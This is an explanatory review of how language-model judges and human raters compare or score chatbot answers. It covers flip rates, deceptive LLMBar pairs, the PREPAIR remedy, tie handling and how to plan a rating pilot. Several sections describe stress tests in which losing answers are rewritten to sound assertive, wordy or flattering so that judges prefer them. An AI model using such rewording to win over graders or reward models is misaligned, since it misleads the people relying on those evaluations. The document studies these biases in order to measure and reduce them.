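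The main test used existing answers from MT-bench. After the judge picked a winner, another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reworded the losing answer, and the judge assessed the pair again. The researchers counted a flip if the reworded answer won. One rewording made the answer assertive, another made it wordy and scholarly, and a third made it flattering. The instructions told o3-mini to leave the factual claims unchanged, including the false ones. The style names are a little loose, since the instruction for the flattering version asked for courtesy and encouragement rather than agreement with the user.

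The table shows how often each rewording produced a flip:

| Judge | Assertive, compared | Assertive, scored | Wordy, compared | Wordy, scored | Flattering, compared | Flattering, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 9.5% | 31.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% | 7.0% | 39.0% | 12.0% | 32.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% | 11.0% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 37.5% | 10.5% |
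| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% | 8.5% | 35.2% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 10.2% |

On average, judges flipped their verdicts about 35% of the time when comparing answers and 9% when scoring them, whichever style the losing answer was given. Larger judges did not consistently flip less often. When the losing answer was made assertive, the large Llama flipped more often than the small one, while the large Qwen flipped less often than the small Qwen.

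A flip is a change from the judge's own earlier verdict, and a few flips may have corrected a bad first choice. The experiment also didn't have o3-mini rewrite the losing answers in a plain style, which would have shown how much of the 35% had nothing to do with confidence, wordiness or flattery. Some of those answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have fixed their clumsy sentences while making them assertive. Close pairs might also flip after almost any change of wording, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that judges often reversed their choices on repeated runs when their scores for the two answers were nearly equal.

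A second dataset has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, and a program can check whether the answers follow them. One prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and a list of bullet points. The judges had to consider only whether the answers followed the rules. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all of them, then reworded those answers without breaking any, so the correct verdict on each pair was a tie. When comparing the two, the judges tended to prefer the reworded version, which instability alone would not explain. The large judges favoured assertive rewordings most, and the small judges often preferred wordy ones.

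### Robust or insensitive

On these pairs of equal quality, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. This difference does not by itself show that scoring is more accurate, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would score both answers equally in 100% of pairs.

The same doubt applies to the flip rates. Suppose a judge scores the winning answer 6 and the losing answer 5, and an assertive rewording raises the loser to 6. The result is a tie, which doesn't count as a flip, even though the tone added a full point. In a comparison, a much smaller effect could decide the winner. A low flip rate could therefore mean that the tone didn't affect the judge, or only that the scale was too coarse to show the effect. The researchers presumably also rounded the scores before counting ties, since averages weighted by probability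 would hardly ever match exactly, and rounding would hide any slight preference.

Some invented numbers show how much the ties can matter. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better, the worse one sounds more confident, and a judge produces these verdicts:

| Format | Right | Tie | Wrong | Wrong if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | 11% | 80% | 9% | 49% |
| **Comparison** | 62% | 3% | 35% | 36.5% |

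Comparison picks the wrong answer nearly four times as often. But if a developer has to choose one answer from every pair and tosses a coin when there is a tie, half of the 80% will go wrong too. Scoring then errs 49% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin for every pair, and comparison errs 36.5% of the time. In general,

error with ties split = share wrong + ½ × share tied

With 9% of verdicts wrong, scoring would match comparison at a tie rate of 55% and beat it at anything lower.

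Whether to split the ties depends on how the developer handles them. A developer who trains a reward model can leave them out. In the example, the judge would then be wrong on 45% of the remaining scored pairs and 36% of the compared pairs, so comparison would still be more accurate. A developer who sends every tie to a human expert should prefer scoring, because the judge would get only 9% of all pairs wrong, though the expert would have many pairs to review.

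Tripathi and colleagues ran a further test that provides a good reply to the charge of insensitivity. They produced answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules and paired each with an answer that followed them all. A judge was right only if it ranked the answer that followed the rules higher, so giving everything a 6 would have earned nothing. At first, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answers assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially where the answer broke only one or two rules. Scoring stayed about as accurate.

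The winner often changed when judges compared answers side by side, so comparison must have raised the influence of tone relative to the rules. If it had made judges more sensitive to accuracy and style equally, the same answers would have won.

The result is narrower than the flip rates, however. It comes only from the two large judges and the assertive rewording, and the faults, unlike answer B's mistake about the wing, were ones any judge could find by reading the text.

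The researchers also tested whether a more assertive tone could move models up a ranking. Llama 3.3 70B ranked six models on MT-bench, once from comparisons and once from scores that the researchers converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest models in each ranking more assertive. In the ranking from comparisons, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all climbed considerably. The ranking from scores changed less, but its bottom three had been GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which was easily the strongest of the six. The stability of this ranking means little because it placed GPT-4 near the bottom, which suggests that this judge's scores were too coarse to separate ordinary answers.

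### Deceptive answers and ordinary ones

If comparing answers makes a judge more alert to every difference, it should help when the better answer also looks better and hurt when the worse answer looks better. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *The Comparative Trap* by measuring how often judges agreed with people.

For ordinary answers, they used 1,131 human judgments from MT-bench. For deceptive ones, they used 319 pairs of answers from LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. One instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, drug development, fraud detection and more. The second describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and it's the better answer because it gives only one example, as instructed.

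| Judge | Ordinary, scored | Ordinary, compared | Deceptive, scored | Deceptive, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges were more accurate when comparing than when scoring on the ordinary answers, but less accurate on the deceptive ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the impressive answers. But for a fifth judge, the small Llama-3.1-8B, scoring beat comparison by about 13 points on both sets.

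The advantage of comparison on ordinary answers is probably smaller than the table suggests. For MT-bench, the judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which produce many ties. For LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted the scores by probability, which produces hardly any. When they used weighted scores on another 358 ordinary pairs, comparison was still ahead, but its lead for GPT-4o was under 4 points (93.9% against 90.2%) rather than 17. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the lead was still 12 points. On 100 straightforward pairs from LLMBar, also with weighted scores, the two formats were within 4 points of each other for every judge. For a strong judge, then, much of the apparent benefit of comparing ordinary answers may come from avoiding ties.

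Jeong and colleagues use the example of a job interview to explain the trouble with deceptive pairs. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may favour the more fluent speaker, even if the other has better technical skills, because fluency is the easiest thing to compare. They cite psychological research in which people simplified complex choices by attending to a few features.

The researchers had the judge, which appears to have been GPT-3.5-Turbo, list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, and read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. This suggests that it could find the fault but gave it too little weight. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the prompt required the judge to list weaknesses for both answers, and a judge that lists several faults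 in every answer will often include the right one. Counting how often it also listed imaginary faults in the good answers would have helped to settle this.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

The remedy that Jeong and colleagues propose, PREPAIR, keeps the comparison but has the judge analyse each answer alone first:

1. The judge reads the instruction and one answer, and writes a short critique of it.
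2. In a separate conversation, it does the same for the other answer.
3. It then reads both critiques and picks the better answer.

In one of their illustrations, the task is to find the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One answer gives 2x + 5 in a friendly sentence. The other is just "4x + 5", which is correct. Side by side, the first looks more helpful. A judge that sees the first answer alone can't contrast it with a curt one, and is more likely to check the calculus.

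These are the results on the deceptive pairs. In the middle column, the judge could see both answers while writing a critique of each, which tests whether reading them separately matters or whether any critique would work as well.

| Judge | Plain comparison | Critiques with both in view | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
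| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Separate reading clearly mattered for the weaker judges. For GPT-4o it made no difference, and PREPAIR as a whole gained one pair out of 319. The paper reports an average improvement of 24.48%, which is a relative figure and corresponds to about 11 percentage points. (One table in the published version gives Llama-3.1-8B 61.4% for plain comparison, but that row repeats the judge's scoring results from another table.)

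On the ordinary MT-bench answers, PREPAIR was 2 to 4 points less accurate than plain comparison for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and about as accurate for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. It also takes more computing, but the judge can reuse each answer's critique, so ranking ten answers to a prompt by comparing every pair takes 45 verdicts but only ten critiques.

### Stronger judges

The gap between the formats on deceptive pairs fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap amounts to six pairs, which could easily be chance. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a judge that makes few mistakes has little room for a large gap, so the percentage increase in mistakes is a fairer measure. Comparing answers instead of scoring them increased mistakes by 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 46% for GPT-4o-mini, 29% for GPT-4 and 15% for GPT-4o. By this measure, comparison hurt GPT-4 almost as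 much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only GPT-4o did markedly better. One judge is weak evidence that strength removes the problem, particularly since larger judges were not consistently less prone to flips.

A stronger judge also produces more useful scores. *RankJudge* (2026) had 21 judges assess conversations in which the assistant did well and others in which it made a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average scores for the two kinds were more than 4 points apart, while those of the three weakest judges were less than a point apart. A weak judge may therefore seem hard to distract when scoring answers because it barely distinguishes between them.

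Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one of Tripathi's judges, Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge scored four answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. On a scale where random selection earns 0% and always finding the best answer earns 100%, Llama 3.3 70B reached 18.6% and GPT-5.2 reached 69.4%. Llama 3.3 70B's low flip rate under scoring in Tripathi's study was probably due in part to this difficulty telling answers apart.

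### Newer judges and the tie problem

Landesberg also had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two, and the results resemble the invented example. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty of them, and it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When comparing, it called a tie in 3.9%. When it picked a winner, it agreed with the reference scores 75.2% of the time when scoring and 81.1% when comparing. Roughly 10% of all its verdicts were therefore wrong when scoring and 18% when comparing, which makes scoring look almost twice as safe. But with the ties split, GPT-5 was right on 60.5% of pairs when scoring and 80.6% when comparing.

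Many of the ties hid differences that GPT-5 could detect. Among 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally although the reference favoured one answer, it nearly always chose one when it had to compare them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference scores, which came with the data and which Landesberg took as given. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, which accounted for the computing each method used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

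Ties were just as important in *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges notice when a chatbot misuses what a user has told it, for example by insisting on online-only options after the user has said that a mixture is fine. Each of 403 pairs contained one correct answer and one with a single such mistake, matched in style and completeness. Five recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the correct answer higher in 63.0% of pairs when scoring and 89.0% when comparing. But 35.9% of the scored pairs were ties, so the judges scored the wrong answer higher in only about 1%. If the ties were split evenly, the error rate would be 19% for scoring and 11% for comparison.

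Liu and colleagues caution that the high figure for comparison doesn't mean these judges can assess an answer on its own, which is what their benchmark is for. They also matched the style of the two answers, so the wrong one couldn't mislead the judges by sounding more confident or fluent. Their result shows that comparison helps a judge see a real difference, but they didn't test what happens when a superficial difference favors the worse answer.

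The same limit applies to most of the recent evidence in favour of comparison:

- In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with human ratings of news items up to about 4 points more often when comparing, and in one case no more often.
- *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusted models to stress certain values in their answers. Comparisons favoured the adjusted answers 55% to 65% of the time, while scores from 0 to 10 hardly registered the change.
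- *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared twelve systems with a fixed rival and found that the results separated them more reliably than scores did, provided that the order was balanced.

The last of these findings is about reliability, and four judges that all rewarded a confident tone would be very reliable too.

The closest thing to a repeat of Tripathi's experiment with newer judges is *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which had models judge speech recordings that differed in properties such as emotional delivery. When the models compared recordings, they often preferred one kind of delivery, but their scores showed this preference weakly or not at all. This matches the flip rates, but it has the same two possible explanations. The models may have ignored the delivery when scoring, or their scores may have been too coarse to show the preference.

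### What still sways recent judges

Whether style affects the judges of 2026 depends on the style and the test. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges when they compared MT-bench answers; the largest value was 0.010. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five of its language-model judges from 2026, as well as effects of emotional tone and appeals to authority. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), which shares only its main title with the work of Shi and colleagues, found that padding an answer made judges from the Gemini and Llama families more likely to prefer it, made Claude slightly less likely to, and had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

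These results don't necessarily conflict. Norman and colleagues studied how length affected verdicts on existing answers, where the longer one is often better, while the padding test added words to an answer that didn't need them. Similarly, a judge might not favor assertive answers in general but still overrate a wrong answer because it is assertive.

Using several judges may not help much. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, some changes in emotional tone flipped the verdicts of almost every language-model judge, while others flipped almost none. The judges on a panel would therefore make many of the same mistakes.

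Reasoning before the verdict might help more, but the evidence is mixed. When Jeong and colleagues asked judges to explain themselves before comparing two deceptive answers, accuracy fell for four of the six, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 85.9% to 83.1%. In the 2026 evaluation of mitigation strategies, reasoning first was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. The prompts and some of the models differed, so the benefit seems to depend on how the judge reasons. Current reasoning models may also work through a problem at length before they reply, which is quite different from writing a sentence or two about each answer because a prompt asks for it.

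Tripathi and colleagues left testing judges that reason before they rate to future work, and none of these newer experiments changes only the confidence of a written answer and then has a reasoning model judge it in both formats. Such an experiment could use the material in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which takes questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions, and pairs an assertive wrong answer with a hesitant right one, much like the two answers about the wing. It would also need a version of each pair with both answers in the same neutral tone, to separate a preference for confidence from ignorance. A judge that still picks the wrong answer in that version doesn't know the subject, and neither format can fix that.

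## Testing a rating protocol before relying on it

None of the experiments so far varies the source label, the rating format and how confident the answers sound together, so a team can't look up how its raters will respond to all three. It can run a pilot to find out before it collects the ratings it will rely on.

### Four groups and planted pairs

The team randomly assigns raters to four groups. Two groups see which company's model wrote each answer and two don't. In each pair, one group scores single answers from 1 to 7, and the other chooses between two answers or declares a tie. Raters stay in one group throughout, because someone who has seen company names in the first half will probably still be thinking about them in the second. Each rater needs to judge only some of the questions. Haverals and Martin gave each person five of their thirty styles and distributed them so that every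 style appeared under every labelling condition.

In the groups that see names, the software puts the better-known name on the correct answer for half the pairs and on the incorrect answer for the other half. Some of those labels are false, so the team should get ethical approval first, as Haverals and Martin did, and tell raters the truth afterwards.

The pilot depends on planted pairs, in which the team knows which answer is right. An expert picks questions that real models have answered both rightly and wrongly, and an editor or another model rewords the wrong answer to sound confident. The team can start from the prompt in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which calls for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive tone and forbids any change to the facts. In the wing example, the editor could open answer B with "The explanation is straightforward" but couldn't write that faster air "always" has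 lower pressure, because that would add a claim. Someone who hasn't seen the instructions should list the claims in the original and reworded versions of the wrong answer, and the team should drop any pair where the lists differ.

The same pairs without the rewording serve as controls, so the team can distinguish the effect of tone from raters' ignorance of the subject. Each rater sees only one version of each pair. Rewording may also tidy up clumsy prose, so for some pairs the editor should write a third version that is polished but no more confident. The team mixes these pairs with ordinary ones, including some where the confident answer is right, because raters may otherwise learn to distrust confidence.

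Raters should get the same training in the pilot as in the real study. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters practised on five questions and had to reach 80% agreement with experts before they could start.

A rater choosing between a right and a wrong answer can prefer the right one, prefer the wrong one, or call a tie. Scores give the same three outcomes if each rater scores both answers to a question and the team compares the two numbers. The two answers should come far apart in the session, but a rater who looks up the physics for the first may still remember it when scoring the second. As a check, the team can compare the average scores of right and wrong answers using only the first answer each rater saw for each question.

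### How many judgments the pilot needs

Suppose raters prefer the wrong answer 30% of the time in one group, and the team wants to detect a rise to 40% in another. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). So

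n = (1.322 + 0.564)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a slightly simpler formula, which yields about 353 judgments per group. Detecting a rise of only 5 points, from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,377 per group.

Few researchers calculate how large a sample they need. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long machine-written texts, and found none that had done so. Among papers that reported the figures, the medians were three raters and 170 items. With 170 independent judgments in each of two groups, a team could reliably detect a rise from 30% to 45%, but not a much smaller one.

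The 356 judgments have to be independent, and judgments by the same rater aren't. A careless rater is careless on every pair, so the tenth judgment from that person adds less information than a first judgment from someone new. Judgments of the same pair are related too, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. To allow for both, the team multiplies 356 by

1 + (judgments per rater − 1) × r₁ + (judgments per pair − 1) × r₂

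where r₁ is the correlation between two judgments by one rater, and r₂ is the correlation between two raters' judgments of one pair. Suppose r₁ is 0.1 and each rater judges five pairs. The first correction alone raises 356 to 499, which takes 100 raters. If each rater judged fifty pairs instead, the team would need only 43 raters but about 2,100 judgments. Now suppose r₂ is 0.05 and twenty people in each group judge each pair. With five judgments per rater, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 + 0.95 = 2.35, and the total becomes 837. That is 168 raters and 42 pairs, with three judgments to spare.

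These correlations are invented, so a team would have to estimate its own from a small first round. If both groups judge the same pairs, a mistake that is hard for everyone to spot raises the error in both groups, and its effect cancels out when the team subtracts one group's error from the other's. The r₂ in the formula then has to account only for how much the effect of the change being tested varies between pairs, which is usually smaller.

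The correction can be large. One test that Miller examined asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages. Allowing for the overlap made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much information as about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates corrected standard errors.

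Running a model judge many times on one pair makes its verdict on that pair less random but gives no information about other pairs, so the number of pairs matters more than the number of runs. In an example from Miller, where answers are right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier results. In one of his examples, doing so turns every slight preference into a firm verdict and triples the variance between questions.

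### Reading the results

Suppose the pilot has 168 raters in each group, and each judges five planted pairs with confident wording and five with plain wording. These are invented results for the two groups that saw no names, with 840 judgments in each row:

| Format | Wording of the wrong answer | Wrong preferred | Tie | Right preferred | Error with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | Plain | 18% | 46% | 36% | 41% |
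| **Scoring** | Confident | 20% | 46% | 34% | 43% |
| **Comparing** | Plain | 30% | 6% | 64% | 33% |
| **Comparing** | Confident | 40% | 6% | 54% | 43% |

On the confident pairs, raters preferred the wrong answer twice as often when comparing as when scoring. But nearly half of the scored pairs were ties, and counting each tie as half an error gives both formats a 43% error rate. On the plain pairs, comparing had an 8-point advantage over scoring, a format effect that confident wording removed.

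Confident wording raised the error by 10 points in the comparing group and by 2 in the scoring group. The 8-point difference between those rises is the interaction between format and tone. It suggests that comparing made tone more influential, but after the correction for repeated judgments its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, which includes zero. An interaction combines the random error of four percentages rather than two. Detecting one therefore takes roughly twice as many judgments per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and a team that cares most about the interaction should plan for that from the start.

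The next table adds the two groups that saw names. It combines the plain and confident pairs, and counts ties as half an error:

| Format | Names hidden | Better-known name on the right answer | Better-known name on the wrong answer | Source bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | 42% | 39% | 45% | 6 points |
| **Comparing** | 38% | 31% | 45% | 14 points |

Source bias, the difference between the two columns with names, is larger when raters compare answers, so this is also an interaction, again of 8 points and about as uncertain. Some of it could arise because the 7-point scale is coarse. The team can check this by looking at how far the name moved the average score of the same answer.

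If the team had only compared the groups with and without names, ignoring where the names were placed, it would have found no effect. With names visible, the error averages 42% for scoring and 38% for comparing, the same as without them, because the names lower accuracy on half the pairs and raise it on the other half.

Before relying on a rating protocol, the team should run what *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero. For example, the team can split one group in half at random and compare the halves. If such splits often produce "significant" differences, the error bars are too small.

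Blinding may have failed if, in the groups without names, the wrong answer wins more often when the better-known company's model wrote it. Raters may have recognised the model's style, or they may just have liked the writing, so the team needs the guess-the-source test to tell which. Some failures come from the procedure and can't be detected in the results. The raters in *Response drift across frontier large language models* judged answers without names, but they had put the questions to the ten models themselves, so some may have remembered which model wrote which answer.

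Inattentive raters push every result towards an even split. If a fifth of raters click at random, a true rise from 30% to 40% will look like a rise from 34% to 42%, and detecting it will take about 577 independent judgments per group instead of 356. Attentive raters who don't know the subject also split evenly on plain pairs, but unlike random clickers, they still respond to tone and names. A few pairs with an absurd wrong answer help to identify the random clickers, as do scores that never vary and verdicts that come faster than anyone could read.

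The team should decide in advance on a rule for excluding raters and base it only on those easy checks. Excluding people for choosing confident wrong answers would remove the effect the team set out to measure. Low agreement isn't a good reason for exclusion either. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks agreed on only 56% of judgments about which argument was more persuasive.

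### Which format for which purpose

A team without the money for a pilot still has to choose a format. The choice depends on what the ratings are for:

| Purpose | Format | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking close models** | Source-blind comparison in balanced order, with ties allowed | People are usually more consistent when they compare, and scores for similar answers often tie | Moderate for people, mixed for model judges |
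| **Checking a minimum standard** | Absolute scoring against a reference answer or checklist | The winner of a comparison may still be unacceptable | Strong, because it follows from what a comparison records |
| **Collecting training data** | Source-blind comparison, plus a separate check of the facts | Choices predict what people will choose, but they can also reward tone | Weak |
| **Judging facts the rater can't verify** | Absolute scoring, after giving raters a reference answer or an expert's notes | No format supplies missing knowledge | Moderate that raters need help, weak on the format |

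The first entry is the most open to dispute. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* advises against comparison when answers are nearly equal, because a judge that has to choose will invent a difference. Random invented differences do little harm because they average out to an even split over many votes. But a judge that always settles close cases by tone will skew the result, so the advice is sound for a judge known to favour a confident style. The evidence that people are more consistent when they compare comes mostly from tasks simpler than rating chatbot answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also states that comparison often improves agreement, but it cites other work instead of testing this.

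A team that ranks models should also show two answers at a time rather than three or more. In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, two Llama 3 models each ranked sets of three answers. Replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

The difficult part of setting a minimum standard is deciding what a passing score means. *Response drift across frontier large language models* describes one careful procedure, in which raters saw each answer beside an expert-checked reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. A reference answer also helps raters who can't verify the facts themselves, though it may lead them to mark down a correct answer that takes a different approach.

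The entry on training data rests largely on one experiment in which Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on both formats. The separate fact check is meant to catch the kind of errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed. Their finding also supports the last entry, where the evidence for scoring rather than comparing comes from model judges. For weaker judges, PREPAIR's separate critiques are an alternative.

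### What to disclose

Papers often leave out details that readers need to judge the ratings they publish. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for twenty such details, counting any mention. The median paper reported seven. About half described the instructions to raters, 29% mentioned their pay, and 9% gave a standard error or something similar.

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, provide a form that covers most of these details, and recommend completing it before the experiment so that the design is on record. It asks whether raters judged outputs in absolute or relative terms, for the exact wording of the question, and for what raters could see. Neither this form nor the list of twenty has a separate item for hidden sources or for the order of answers. A report of ratings should therefore state:

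- whether raters could see the source, the exact labels if so, and how often raters guessed the source if not
- the format, the scale, the exact question and the order in which answers appeared
- whether raters could call a tie, how many did, and how the analysis counted ties
- who the raters were, what training, pay, time and reference material they had, and how many the team excluded and why
- for a model judge, the exact version, prompt and settings, and the number of runs
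- the number of prompts, of raters, and of judgments per rater and per prompt
- the difference between the models, with a standard error that allows for repeated judgments
- any correction for length or style, alongside the uncorrected result.

Ties are worth reporting separately because including or excluding them can change a result substantially. In *MindTailor* (2026), two model judges agreed on 66% of comparisons when ties counted as verdicts and on 82% when ties were excluded.

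The team should also publish the individual ratings, without identifying the raters, because even careful summaries contain mistakes. For example, Mei and colleagues' model paragraph describing their own study gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.
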